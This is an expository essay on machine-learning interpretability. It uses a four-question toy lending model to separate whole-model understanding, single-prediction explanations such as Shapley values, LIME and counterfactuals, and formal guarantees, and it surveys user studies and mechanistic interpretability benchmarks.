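# Whether interpretability is one property or several, and how much of each a given use requires

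## The three things an interpretable model might offer

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability in machine learning as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". People often call for it in lending, medicine and criminal justice, where a model's outputs can change someone's life. But the definition does not specify what needs explaining, and people who ask for an interpretable model may want different things. Some want to understand the whole model, some want to know why it produced a particular output, and some want proof that it will always behave in a certain way.

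### What a trained model is

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. Training sets those numbers from data, and once it ends the function is fixed. The three physicists take it as an axiom that a machine-learned model differs from a classical one, such as Newton's law of gravity, only in size.

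A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the unit computes max(0, w·x + b). Each of these steps is school arithmetic, but the network is hard to understand because it has so many units, each feeding the next layer, and because a unit halfway through need not stand for anything people have a word for.

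Secrecy is a separate problem. Gambhir and colleagues count proprietary language models as uninterpretable because users cannot see inside them, but most readers would understand a large network little better if a company published every weight. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that the structure of large networks makes them "incomprehensible to humans" and that reasoning about them by hand is impossible. The networks in that study had only 300 ReLU units each. Since each unit either passes its total on or outputs zero, a naive check of every combination could involve 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

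### A lender with four questions

A much smaller model will be useful throughout. Suppose a lender asks every applicant four yes-or-no questions and adds up points.

| Fact about the applicant | Points if true |
|---|---|
| Steady income | 3 |
| No missed payments | 2 |
| Savings | 2 |
| Owns a home | 1 |

The lender approves anyone with 4 points or more. Four yes-or-no facts allow 2^4 = 16 possible applicants, and 9 of them get the loan. The parameters are the four point values and the threshold. A loan officer could have chosen them, or a training algorithm could have learned them from records of who repaid. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses a similar method, logistic regression, and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression also adds up weighted facts, then turns the total into a probability.

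The table shows how the model decides in general, but a two-part rule describes the same decisions. The lender approves applicants with a steady income if they have at least one other point in their favour, and approves applicants without a steady income only if they have both savings and a clean payment record. The first part accounts for seven approvals and the second for two. Anyone who understands the rule can work out the decision for every possible applicant. They may also notice that owning a home almost never matters, which is easy to miss in the table. It changes the decision only for people who have a steady income, a missed payment and no savings.

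One approved applicant has a steady income, has never missed a payment, owns a home and has no savings, for a total of 6 points. Income and payment record alone bring 5 points, which is enough whatever the other two answers are, so those two facts explain the approval. Income and the home bring 4, which is also enough, so they explain it too. Both explanations are true, and whoever explains the decision has to choose between them or give both. Neither explanation shows how the lender would treat somebody with no steady income.

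Proving that a model can never do something requires first specifying what that thing is. Suppose a regulator wants to be sure that the lender never approves a person who has missed a payment and also lacks a steady income. Four of the sixteen applicants fit that description. The highest-scoring of them has savings and a home, which give 3 points, one short of approval, so this proves that the lender rejects all four. Suppose instead that the regulator wants to be sure that nobody without a steady income gets a loan. This cannot be proved, because an applicant with only a clean payment record and savings scores 4 points and is approved.

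These requests differ in what an answer must cover and in who makes them. An answer about the model in general has to cover all sixteen applicants and show how the points lead to each decision, while an answer about one approval can ignore the other fifteen applicants. A proof covers every applicant in a stated group, but it concerns a single stated limit, and a regulator could accept it from a trusted auditor without seeing the points. That proof would not help a rejected applicant who wants to know what went wrong.

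Still, the toy model is too easy a case. Its table of points fits on a card, and a patient reader can get all three answers from it in a few minutes, which nobody can do with a network of 300 units.

### Where the division comes from

The demand for proof is the oldest of the three. Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that software meets a stated requirement. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces it to work by Floyd, Hoare and Naur in the late 1960s, with a forerunner by Turing in the late 1940s. These early proofs were pen-and-paper work on tiny programs. Aircraft makers now use automated versions of the method when they certify flight software.

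Researchers began verifying neural networks late, and started with small ones. Urban and Miné credit the first method to Pulina and Tacchella, who tried it on a network with three units between input and output. By 2017, Katz and colleagues could work on 45 prototype networks for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions. They proved, among other properties, that a network never issues a "clear of conflict" advisory when an intruding aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. They wanted automatic proofs as a substitute for understanding, because they had given up on anyone reading the network.

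In machine learning, Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas, which fall into two broad categories. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?" and comes in several kinds, depending on which part of the model or its training a person understands. Post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" and includes verbal justifications, pictures and examples of similar cases offered after the fact. People, for example, explain their decisions even though nobody can find those decisions by inspecting the brain. Lipton did not think the division absolute, since some methods applied after training try to discover what a parameter does, which concerns how the model works.

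A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim separated global from local interpretability. Global interpretability means knowing what patterns are present in general. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. They proposed the distinction as one of several hypotheses, to be tested by experiment, about what might make two tasks need similar explanations. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, made it a definition. They called a model globally interpretable if people can follow the entire reasoning that leads to all the possible outcomes, and locally interpretable if people can understand only the reasons for a single decision. They also observed that research communities used "explanation" differently. Machine-learning researchers mostly tried to describe how opaque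 models work, while data-mining researchers cared more about explaining decisions, whether or not they knew how the models worked.

Lipton's division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is different from the division between global and local understanding. The first depends on whether understanding comes from the model itself or from something produced afterwards, and the second depends on how many cases the understanding covers. An engineer can give an explanation that is both global and post-hoc by training a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests, to imitate a neural network and then presenting the tree as an account of the whole network. Adding up one applicant's points on the lender's card gives a local explanation that comes from the model itself.

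The threefold division draws on two literatures that developed separately, though *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) combines them in the formula "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". Certification, which includes verification and testing, takes place before a product goes into use, when the manufacturer has to convince an authority that it works correctly. Explanation takes place whenever somebody needs it during the product's life. This scheme separates proof from everything else. Other authors divide the field differently, and the convenience of the threefold division does not make it more correct than the alternatives.

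There is some evidence that the distinction between global and local explanations matters in practice. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations, and none of them reported deploying a technique for explaining a model as a whole. About twenty of the fifty were not using explanation tools of any kind, so the finding rests on the other thirty, who mostly described organisations that had deployed explanations of single predictions.

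### A muddle of words

The standard vocabulary does not make these distinctions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses "interpretability" for a model's overall behaviour and logic, and "explainability" for the rationale behind an individual prediction. On that usage, a person who can read the lender's card has interpretability, and the applicant who learns the reason for an approval has explainability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the American standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, nearly reverses the two terms. It uses "explainability" for the mechanisms of a system and "how" it reached a decision, and "interpretability" for "why" it did so and what the output means to the user.

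Gambhir and colleagues use the two terms differently, with interpretability referring to a model's structure and explainability to connecting that structure to what scientists already know. In this sense, a lending model would be explainable if somebody could relate its points to an established theory of why people default. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, ties interpretability to what a person can understand from the model alone and reserves explainability for the methods that produce explanations of it.

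Many people do not distinguish interpretability from explainability. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) acknowledges a difference in meaning but uses the terms interchangeably. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked fifteen practitioners and researchers to define and distinguish the two terms, and found no consensus on what explainability means. Zhong (October 2026), in *GFGE*, found the terminology still inconsistent.

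"Transparency" also has more than one meaning. Lipton uses it for a person's understanding of a model's mechanism. NIST uses it for the extent to which information about a system is available to the people who deal with it, which a company might achieve by publishing documents that explain very little. In a technical specification on the subject, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term, defined as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. An umbrella term is sensible in a document meant to help companies comply with rules that use all three words, but it is less helpful for working out whether the words name one property or several.

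Each of these things should have its own name. From here on, we use "interpretability" only as a loose label for the whole subject, and the terms below have fixed meanings.

- *Whole-model understanding* is a person's grasp of how a model turns any input into an output. The surveys call this global interpretability.
- A *per-prediction explanation* is an account of why a model gave one particular output. The surveys call this local interpretability.
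- A *formal guarantee* is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The exact statement of that property is the *specification*. The regulator's rule about missed payments and steady income is a specification, and the lender's model satisfies it.
- A *post-hoc explanation* is one that a separate method produces after training. It may concern one prediction or the whole model.

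### Three claims to test

People who divide interpretability in this way usually do so to support three claims, as well as to tidy the language. Each claim could turn out to be false.

One claim is that the properties are distinct, so a model can offer one without the others. The toy lender example counts against this, if anything, because a reader who understands the card can work out the explanations and the proofs from it. Leblanc supports the claim for models in general, saying that an interpretable model gives its user "clarity, not a guarantee".

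Another claim, that researchers can score each property separately, does not follow from the properties being distinct. Two properties can have different definitions even though every available test of one also measures the other, as a written arithmetic exam also tests reading. If this is true of understanding, explanation and proof, separate scores for them would give a false impression of precision.

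The last claim is that the level a use requires should rise with the stakes, meaning how severe, reversible and widespread the consequences of an error are, and who bears them. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept part of this, holding that explanation is unnecessary where unacceptable results would have no significant consequences. But they also exempt problems that people have studied well and tested in real use, and their examples of systems that need no explanation include aircraft collision avoidance, where an error can kill. In the same year, Katz and colleagues described an urgent need for formal guarantees about networks built for that job. The two positions are compatible only if high stakes can call for more proof without calling for more explanation. In that case, interpretability would have no single level that rises with the stakes.

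## Understanding a model as a whole

Most models in use are larger than the lender's card, and people who call one of them understandable may mean different things. Lipton divided transparency into three kinds, depending on whether a person understands the entire model, its separate parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

*Simulatability* is how well a person can work out a model's output from its input. Lipton wrote that, in the strictest sense, a person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once. In practice, this means using the input and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thought the range of plausible times could span only a few orders of magnitude, because human patience and memory are limited.

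A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The lender's card is decomposable because "3 points for a steady income" makes sense without the rest of the card.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, provably arrives at a single solution, even on data not yet collected. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, and added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

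Lipton rejected the common claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with 10,000 terms shows why. At five seconds a term, a person would need about fourteen hours to work through one prediction, so the model is not simulatable. It is decomposable if its inputs are readable, but the meaning of each weight depends on the other 9,999 terms. In Lipton's example, a model may link flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also takes account of old age, infancy and weak immunity. The large model's training is still easy to analyse, provided there are enough data to determine the weights.

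A decision tree 200 levels deep applies at most 200 tests to any one case, which a patient person could work through within an hour. According to *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), explaining a single case in a tree of depth d takes at most d tests, but the whole tree can contain up to 2^d − 1. At depth 200 that is about 1.6 × 10^60. Real trees are far smaller because the training algorithm runs out of records to split, but a tree grown from a million records could still contain hundreds of thousands of tests. The trees in the 2025 study stop at depth six, which allows 63. Lipton saw this gap between the size of a model and the work of running it, and suggested that simulatability might need a version for each. A linear model has no such gap, since every term contributes to every prediction.

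The deep tree is also hard to call decomposable. A single test may be easy to understand, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 150. But a test at level 120 applies only to cases that have gone through 119 earlier tests, so a person can understand the condition being tested and still have little idea of its role in the tree.

Suppose a tiny model approves an applicant whenever 2a − b + 4c is more than 1, where a, b and c are numbers that another program computes from the applicant's bank records. A schoolchild could simulate the model by hand, but nobody could say what about an applicant leads to approval. Sokol and Vogt (2023) give a similar example in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, a short linear model whose inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent things internally. They conclude that no form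 of reasoning about such a model would help much.

So a model can be decomposable without being simulatable, and vice versa. The tiny model is a problem for defining understanding as simulatability, because a person can do all of its arithmetic correctly and learn nothing about how it treats borrowers.

The meaning of algorithmic transparency has since changed. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. Their example is a method that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the term similarly. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, divide the subject differently. They count a neural network as transparent at the level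 of the model because someone can write it down in mathematical terms. They also grant that its designers often choose the number and size of its layers by rule of thumb, and that training may not reach the same solution twice.

A standard that every network meets in theory is too weak to be useful here. Lipton's original version is stricter, but it concerns training rather than the trained model. Knowing that training leads to a single solution helps someone who has to retrain the model every month, but it doesn't explain how that solution turns an applicant's answers into a decision. Whole-model understanding therefore depends on simulatability and decomposability, and researchers have mostly tried to measure simulatability.

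### Counting the parts

The easiest measure to apply is a count of rules, parameters or levels, which needs no volunteers and which anyone can check. But it scores the tiny unreadable model, with three weights and a threshold, as more interpretable than the lender's card, with four point values and a threshold.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a revised version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, calls the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". In the paper's account, their form matters as well as their number, since a specialist can treat "neurological disorder" as one unit although it covers many diseases. It may also matter whether the units form a hierarchy, and whether they combine by simple addition or in some less natural way.

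Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much some of these differences burden a reader. They wrote sets of rules about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The team recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not spend minutes stuck on a single question.

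Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each newly defined concept added about six. Repeating the same condition in more lines had no significant effect. Contrary to what the team had expected, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a named concept separately than when the same condition appeared unnamed within longer lines.

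A count that weights a new line and a new concept equally is therefore wrong by a factor of about six, at least for rules of this type. None of the variations significantly affected accuracy, but the design made such an effect hard to detect. The team had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and had excluded more than half of the recruits based on practice questions, including many who could not do the task.

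### Asking people to predict the output

Researchers can test whether people understand a model instead of inferring it from the model's size. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they predict how a change to the input would affect the output, or find a change that would produce a different output.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, and recorded their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw details of apartments in New York and, in the first two experiments, guessed what price a model would predict for each. The model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others, and some saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. The two-fact formula was $350,000 for each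 bathroom, plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000. Everybody saw the same apartments, and the models gave the same rounded prediction for all the ordinary ones, so differences in the results came from how the team presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model best, as the team had expected. Those who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same pattern.

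The team also tested whether people who could see the formula would notice its mistakes. Both formulas leave out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimate before they encountered the model. The fourth experiment used only the two-fact formula, which people had predicted best. The difference returned there, except among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. The team suspects that the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment's unusual layout.

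A second weakness of these experiments is that the formula stayed on the screen while people answered, so a good score might show only that they could read it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared answers with and without the explanation in view. Their 340 participants predicted the outputs of a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. In place of the network, participants studied a simpler stand-in, which was a decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two. The team chose test cases on which the stand-in agreed with the network 90% of the time.

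With the tree in view, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they predicted 63.9% for each, compared with 50% for guessing. Weights were easier to remember, and people who had studied them predicted 72.3% of the wine outputs from memory. For mushrooms, where the attributes combine in less regular ways, people predicted less accurately with the weights than with the tree, even when they could see the explanation (65.6% against 78.7%). The size of the explanation had no significant effect, but the range was narrow, with trees of two or three levels and lists of three or six weights.

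Counterfactual simulation was much harder. Participants had to change one attribute of a wine so that the network would classify it differently, and they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with the tree. This is partly because the stand-ins' boundary between good and bad wine differs from the network's, so a person could understand a stand-in perfectly and still fail.

People can also predict a model's outputs correctly while misunderstanding the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wiggly curves. Each curve came with a heatmap meant to highlight the stretch that determined its class. A peak in that stretch always meant one class and a valley the other. Each heatmap explained a single output, but anyone who worked out this rule would have understood the whole classifier.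 The 51 people with fully correct heatmaps predicted 69% of the outputs on average. Only 14 of them could describe the rule afterwards, and some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern. A few may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, but that would not explain why others confidently described a different one.

Because such experiments are slow and expensive, some researchers now replace the human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these substitutes can make their predictions without using the explanation. If a language model can guess the output from the input alone, a high score is not evidence that the explanation would help a person.

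### Scoring explanations of neural networks

Nobody tries to simulate a large neural network by hand. *Mechanistic interpretability* research explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal components. Some researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that carries out one task. Others train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity inside the first as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept.

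One way to score a circuit is to disable everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. This is a test of *faithfulness*, meaning how far an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Let m(N) be the full network's score on a task, m(C) the score of the circuit alone, and m(0) the score with everything disabled. A common measure is

(m(C) − m(0)) / (m(N) − m(0)).

If the network scores 90, the circuit 74 and the disabled network 10, the circuit has recovered 64 of 80 points, or 80%. This result means little unless the researchers also report the circuit's size, because a circuit consisting of the whole network would recover 100%. A matching average also doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the network agree on individual inputs. Until recently, researchers had no standard way to compare methods of finding circuits. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability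 Can Be Actionable*, credit the 2025 benchmark MIB with providing one.

Researchers can also intervene on a component and check whether the effect matches their prediction. If a feature represents politeness, strengthening it should make a language model more polite without changing its arithmetic. Results have been disappointing. In AxBench, another 2025 benchmark cited by Orgad and colleagues, plain prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The features could still be right, since an accurate description of a mechanism may be a poor tool for controlling it.

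Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more damaging complaint in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Intervening on one feature often alters several behaviours, the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features may each seem to control the same behaviour. They illustrate the last problem with a system that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever the system chooses the masculine form could stand for "doctor", which would be a sign of bias, or for "male", which would not. Only a test that breaks the pattern in the training data, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, can distinguish the two.

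For real networks, no one has a known correct explanation against which to test an interpretability method. *Pando* (2026) addresses this by training language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, that follow a randomly generated decision tree. The researchers therefore already know the rule that a method has to recover. Each case has ten fields, and the tree uses between one and four of them. Because the researchers do not assume that the model stores the rule as a tree, the benchmark can check whether a method finds the fields that drive a decision, but not whether it correctly explains how the network computes that decision. The trees are also very small, as a complete tree with four levels has only 15 tests.

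A third kind of score measures whether another competent analyst would reach the same result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a procedure for claims about circuits. The analyst lists every choice of method that a competent person could defend, repeats the analysis for each combination, and reports the share of analyses that support the most common conclusion. If 60 out of 100 analyses agree, the share is 0.6, and a regulator who tolerates 5% disagreement would reject the claim. In the study's test on one model and one task, claims about circuits failed this check. A planned repeat on a second model had not yet been done, so it is too early to say how general the problem is.

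Published claims often go beyond what their methods can establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used language models to rate 186 claims from interpretability research. Between 34% and 51% of the claims did this, depending on the rater. The raters agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain. A typical mistake was to report "the" circuit for a task without checking whether a different circuit would do as well.

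Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if repeated runs and small disturbances lead to the same mechanism, and predictive if it correctly predicts behaviour under new conditions.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
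| Concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show the parts of the input a network weighted most | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept in the network's activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. The ratings are the team's own judgement, made without a scoring procedure that others could repeat, but some have evidence behind them. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which a feature for refusing requests, found by analysing text in chat format, did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

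Even a method that met all three standards would leave a good deal unexplained. Orgad and colleagues point out that many mechanistic studies of language models examine the prediction of a single next token (a word or part of a word), whereas people use these models to write whole documents. A circuit for one narrow task explains only part of a model, which limits its value in safety decisions about the most capable systems. None of these scores involves a reader, either. Orgad and colleagues observe that a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" is of little help to a developer trying to fix a fault. Understanding a whole model requires both mechanistic scores, which test whether an account of the model is true, and simulation experiments, which test whether people can use that account.

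### Transparency without comprehension

Sokol and Vogt put the general point in their subtitle: transparency is "necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility". A transparent model gives people accurate information about how it works. To comprehend it, somebody still has to reason from that information, and what they can work out depends on what they already know. Sokol had earlier expressed this with Flach as a formula:

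Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context).

The context includes the purpose of the explanation and the background of the person receiving it.

The claim that transparency is insufficient has good support. Sokol and Vogt describe a decision tree that is fully open to inspection but too large to take in until someone extracts a few short rules from it. They also cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people looking at a decision tree tended to pick the top question as the most important, though it isn't necessarily. The lender's card is a smaller example, since the two-part rule makes clear what is easy to miss in the table of points.

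Whether transparency is necessary is less clear. In the apartment experiments, people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions predicted its output better than people who saw its formula. If comprehension means being able to predict the output, they comprehended the model better even though it was less transparent to them. Sokol and Vogt could reply that those people had merely learned to guess well on ordinary apartments and didn't know why the model produced its predictions. This seems right, but anyone who gives that reply can no longer treat success at forward simulation as proof of understanding, and most of the available measurements are of forward simulation.

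### The model and its reader

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defends calling a model interpretable without saying for whom, which is odd if comprehension depends on what a person knows. It argues that once somebody has fixed the premises, the degree to which a model is interpretable is a formal property that follows from the mathematical constraints the model satisfies. Researchers can then check it by analysis or calculation. The paper reserves user studies for claims about people, such as that a human can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

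This approach has some merit. No reader can hold 10,000 weights in mind, and nobody needs an experiment to establish that. A formal test also takes less work than an experiment and gives the same answer every time. But the framework's premises include choices that depend on the user, and most of the dispute is about those choices. Someone has to decide which inputs count as meaningful and how many steps count as few, and a cardiologist and a patient would decide differently.

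The experiments are also evidence against treating understanding as a property of the model alone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed how well people could predict a model by changing what those people saw of it, without changing the model's predictions. In Baer and colleagues' study, people with equally accurate heatmaps fell into two groups, one that predicted the outputs very well and one that hardly did better than chance. Sokol and Vogt note that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, but that with repeated exposure they learn to treat a group of items as one. A loan officer who has used the same card for ten years may therefore take in at a glance what a new colleague has to add up.

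Whole-model understanding is therefore best treated as a relation between a model, a way of presenting it and a reader. The model sets an upper limit on understanding, and counts and formal tests can estimate that limit. Only a test on similar people can show how close a given person comes to it, and the result will depend on whether those tested could still see the model when they answered.

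## Explaining a single prediction

Someone the lender has turned down needs an explanation of that one decision but doesn't need to understand the whole model. Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation for single decisions. Some divide the credit for an output among the inputs, some describe a change that would have led to a different output, and some point to similar past cases. Language models can also write out their reasoning. Any of these explanations can be clear and convincing and still misdescribe what the model did.

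### Dividing the credit among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to the output. In an example from Honegger's *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a house's size raises its predicted price by 50,000 and its location raises it by another 30,000.

Contributions are hard to separate when features work together. The lender's card gives 3 points for a steady income, but income alone never brings approval, so its share of the credit depends on the other answers. Much of the literature uses a solution from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, treats the features as the players and the gap between the model's output for this person and its average output as the winnings.

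Imagine learning the facts about an applicant one at a time, in random order. Each new fact may raise or lower the chance of approval, and that change is the fact's contribution in that order. Its *Shapley value* is its average contribution over all possible orders. As Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) write it in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the value of feature j is

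Φ_j = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ].

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J have this applicant's values and the others vary. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in J come before j.

The approved applicant from earlier has a steady income, a clean payment record and a home, but no savings. If every unknown fact is equally likely to be true or false, the chance of approval is 9/16 before anyone learns any of these facts.

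One term in the value for income has J = {savings}. Eight of the sixteen possible applicants have no savings, and three of those eight get the loan, so v(J) is 3/8. Four of the eight also have a steady income, and three of those four get the loan, so the chance rises to 3/4, a contribution of 3/8. Two of the 24 possible orders begin with savings followed by income, so the weight is 1/12 and the term is 1/12 × 3/8 = 6/192. The eight terms for income add up to 75/192.

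| Fact | Shapley value | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 75/192 | +39.1 |
| Clean payment record | 19/192 | +9.9 |
| No savings | −21/192 | −10.9 |
| Owns a home | 11/192 | +5.7 |

The four values add up to 84/192, or 7/16, which is exactly the gap between the base rate of 9/16 and certain approval.

Shapley values are easy to misread. The negative value for savings means that somebody who did not yet know all the other facts would, on average, have become less confident of approval on learning that the applicant had no savings. It does not mean that savings would have helped this applicant, who already has 6 points and would get the same result with them. People tend to look for causes in such numbers, but Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, cite research arguing that Shapley values do not meet that need.

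The method's appeal is partly mathematical. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts Shapley's proof that only one way of dividing the credit satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the whole gap. Two features that always make the same difference must get the same credit, and a feature that never makes a difference must get none. The credits for a weighted sum of two models must equal the same weighted sum of each model's credits.

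But the proof takes v as given, and somebody has to decide how the unknown features vary. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) compares two common choices. In the marginal version, the unknown features vary without regard to the known ones. In the conditional version, they take values that are typical for people with the known features. Suppose the lender also records car ownership, which the card ignores, and the car owners are exactly the people with a steady income. The marginal version gives the car no credit. The conditional version splits the credit for income equally between income and the car, even though the model never uses the car. An auditor who wants to know what the model uses should therefore avoid the conditional version.

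Computing time is a more practical problem. The number of possible sets of features grows from 16 with four features to more than a billion with thirty. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Software for large models therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, although some kinds of model, such as decision trees, have fast exact methods.

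### Fitting a simple model nearby

Another popular method, LIME, approximates the model with a simple one that has to match it only near the case in question. The software makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits the simple model to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the input. The simple model is usually linear, and its weights serve as the explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) turns each weight into a contribution by multiplying it by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

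The answer depends on which applicants count as close, and neither of the following choices is wrong. On the lender's card, a linear model that weights all sixteen applicants equally gives the approved applicant's income a contribution of 5/16, the payment record 3/16, the lack of savings −3/16 and the home 1/16. A narrower fit might use only this applicant and the four who differ in a single answer. Of those four, only the one without a steady income is turned down, so this fit attributes the approval entirely to income.

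The table below gives four attributions for the same decision. The second row also uses Shapley values, but compares the applicant with someone who has none of the four things on the card rather than with the average.

| Method | Steady income | Clean payments | No savings | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, unknown facts equally likely either way | 0.39 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who scores 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
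| Linear fit to all sixteen applicants | 0.31 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| Linear fit to applicants who differ in at most one answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Income ranks first in every row. The rows differ on whether the lack of savings counted against the applicant, and on whether the home mattered as much as the payment record, less, or not at all. They differ even though the model has only four features and the calculations contain no errors.

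Explanation methods can disagree widely on real models. Chen and Storchan, who worked at JPMorgan, reported low agreement between methods both in published comparisons and in the bank's own research. Günther and colleagues cite similar findings and add that changing a method's settings can change its results. A lender with something to hide can therefore choose among different explanations.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), however, proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues from admittedly anecdotal experience that different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model. These findings could be consistent with the evidence of disagreement, since methods can agree on the main features and disagree on the rest, as they do in the table.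 The third most important feature may not matter to a data scientist, but it may matter most to an applicant who can't change their income and could change that feature instead.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the strict definition that Günther and colleagues use, it is the input x + v, where x is the original input and v is the smallest change that alters the model's classification. For the approved applicant, that change is losing the steady income, which leaves 3 points.

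Chen and Storchan use a loan to contrast counterfactuals with feature attribution. Attribution supports "without enough income, she won't get the loan", while a counterfactual supports "if she increased her income, she would get it". The counterfactual is more useful to someone who has been refused a loan. An applicant with a steady income and nothing else has 3 points, and any one of the other three facts would be enough for approval. All three changes are equally close if each answer counts the same, but nobody can undo a missed payment, and few people would buy a home to qualify for a small loan. A useful measure of closeness therefore has to reflect what people can realistically change.

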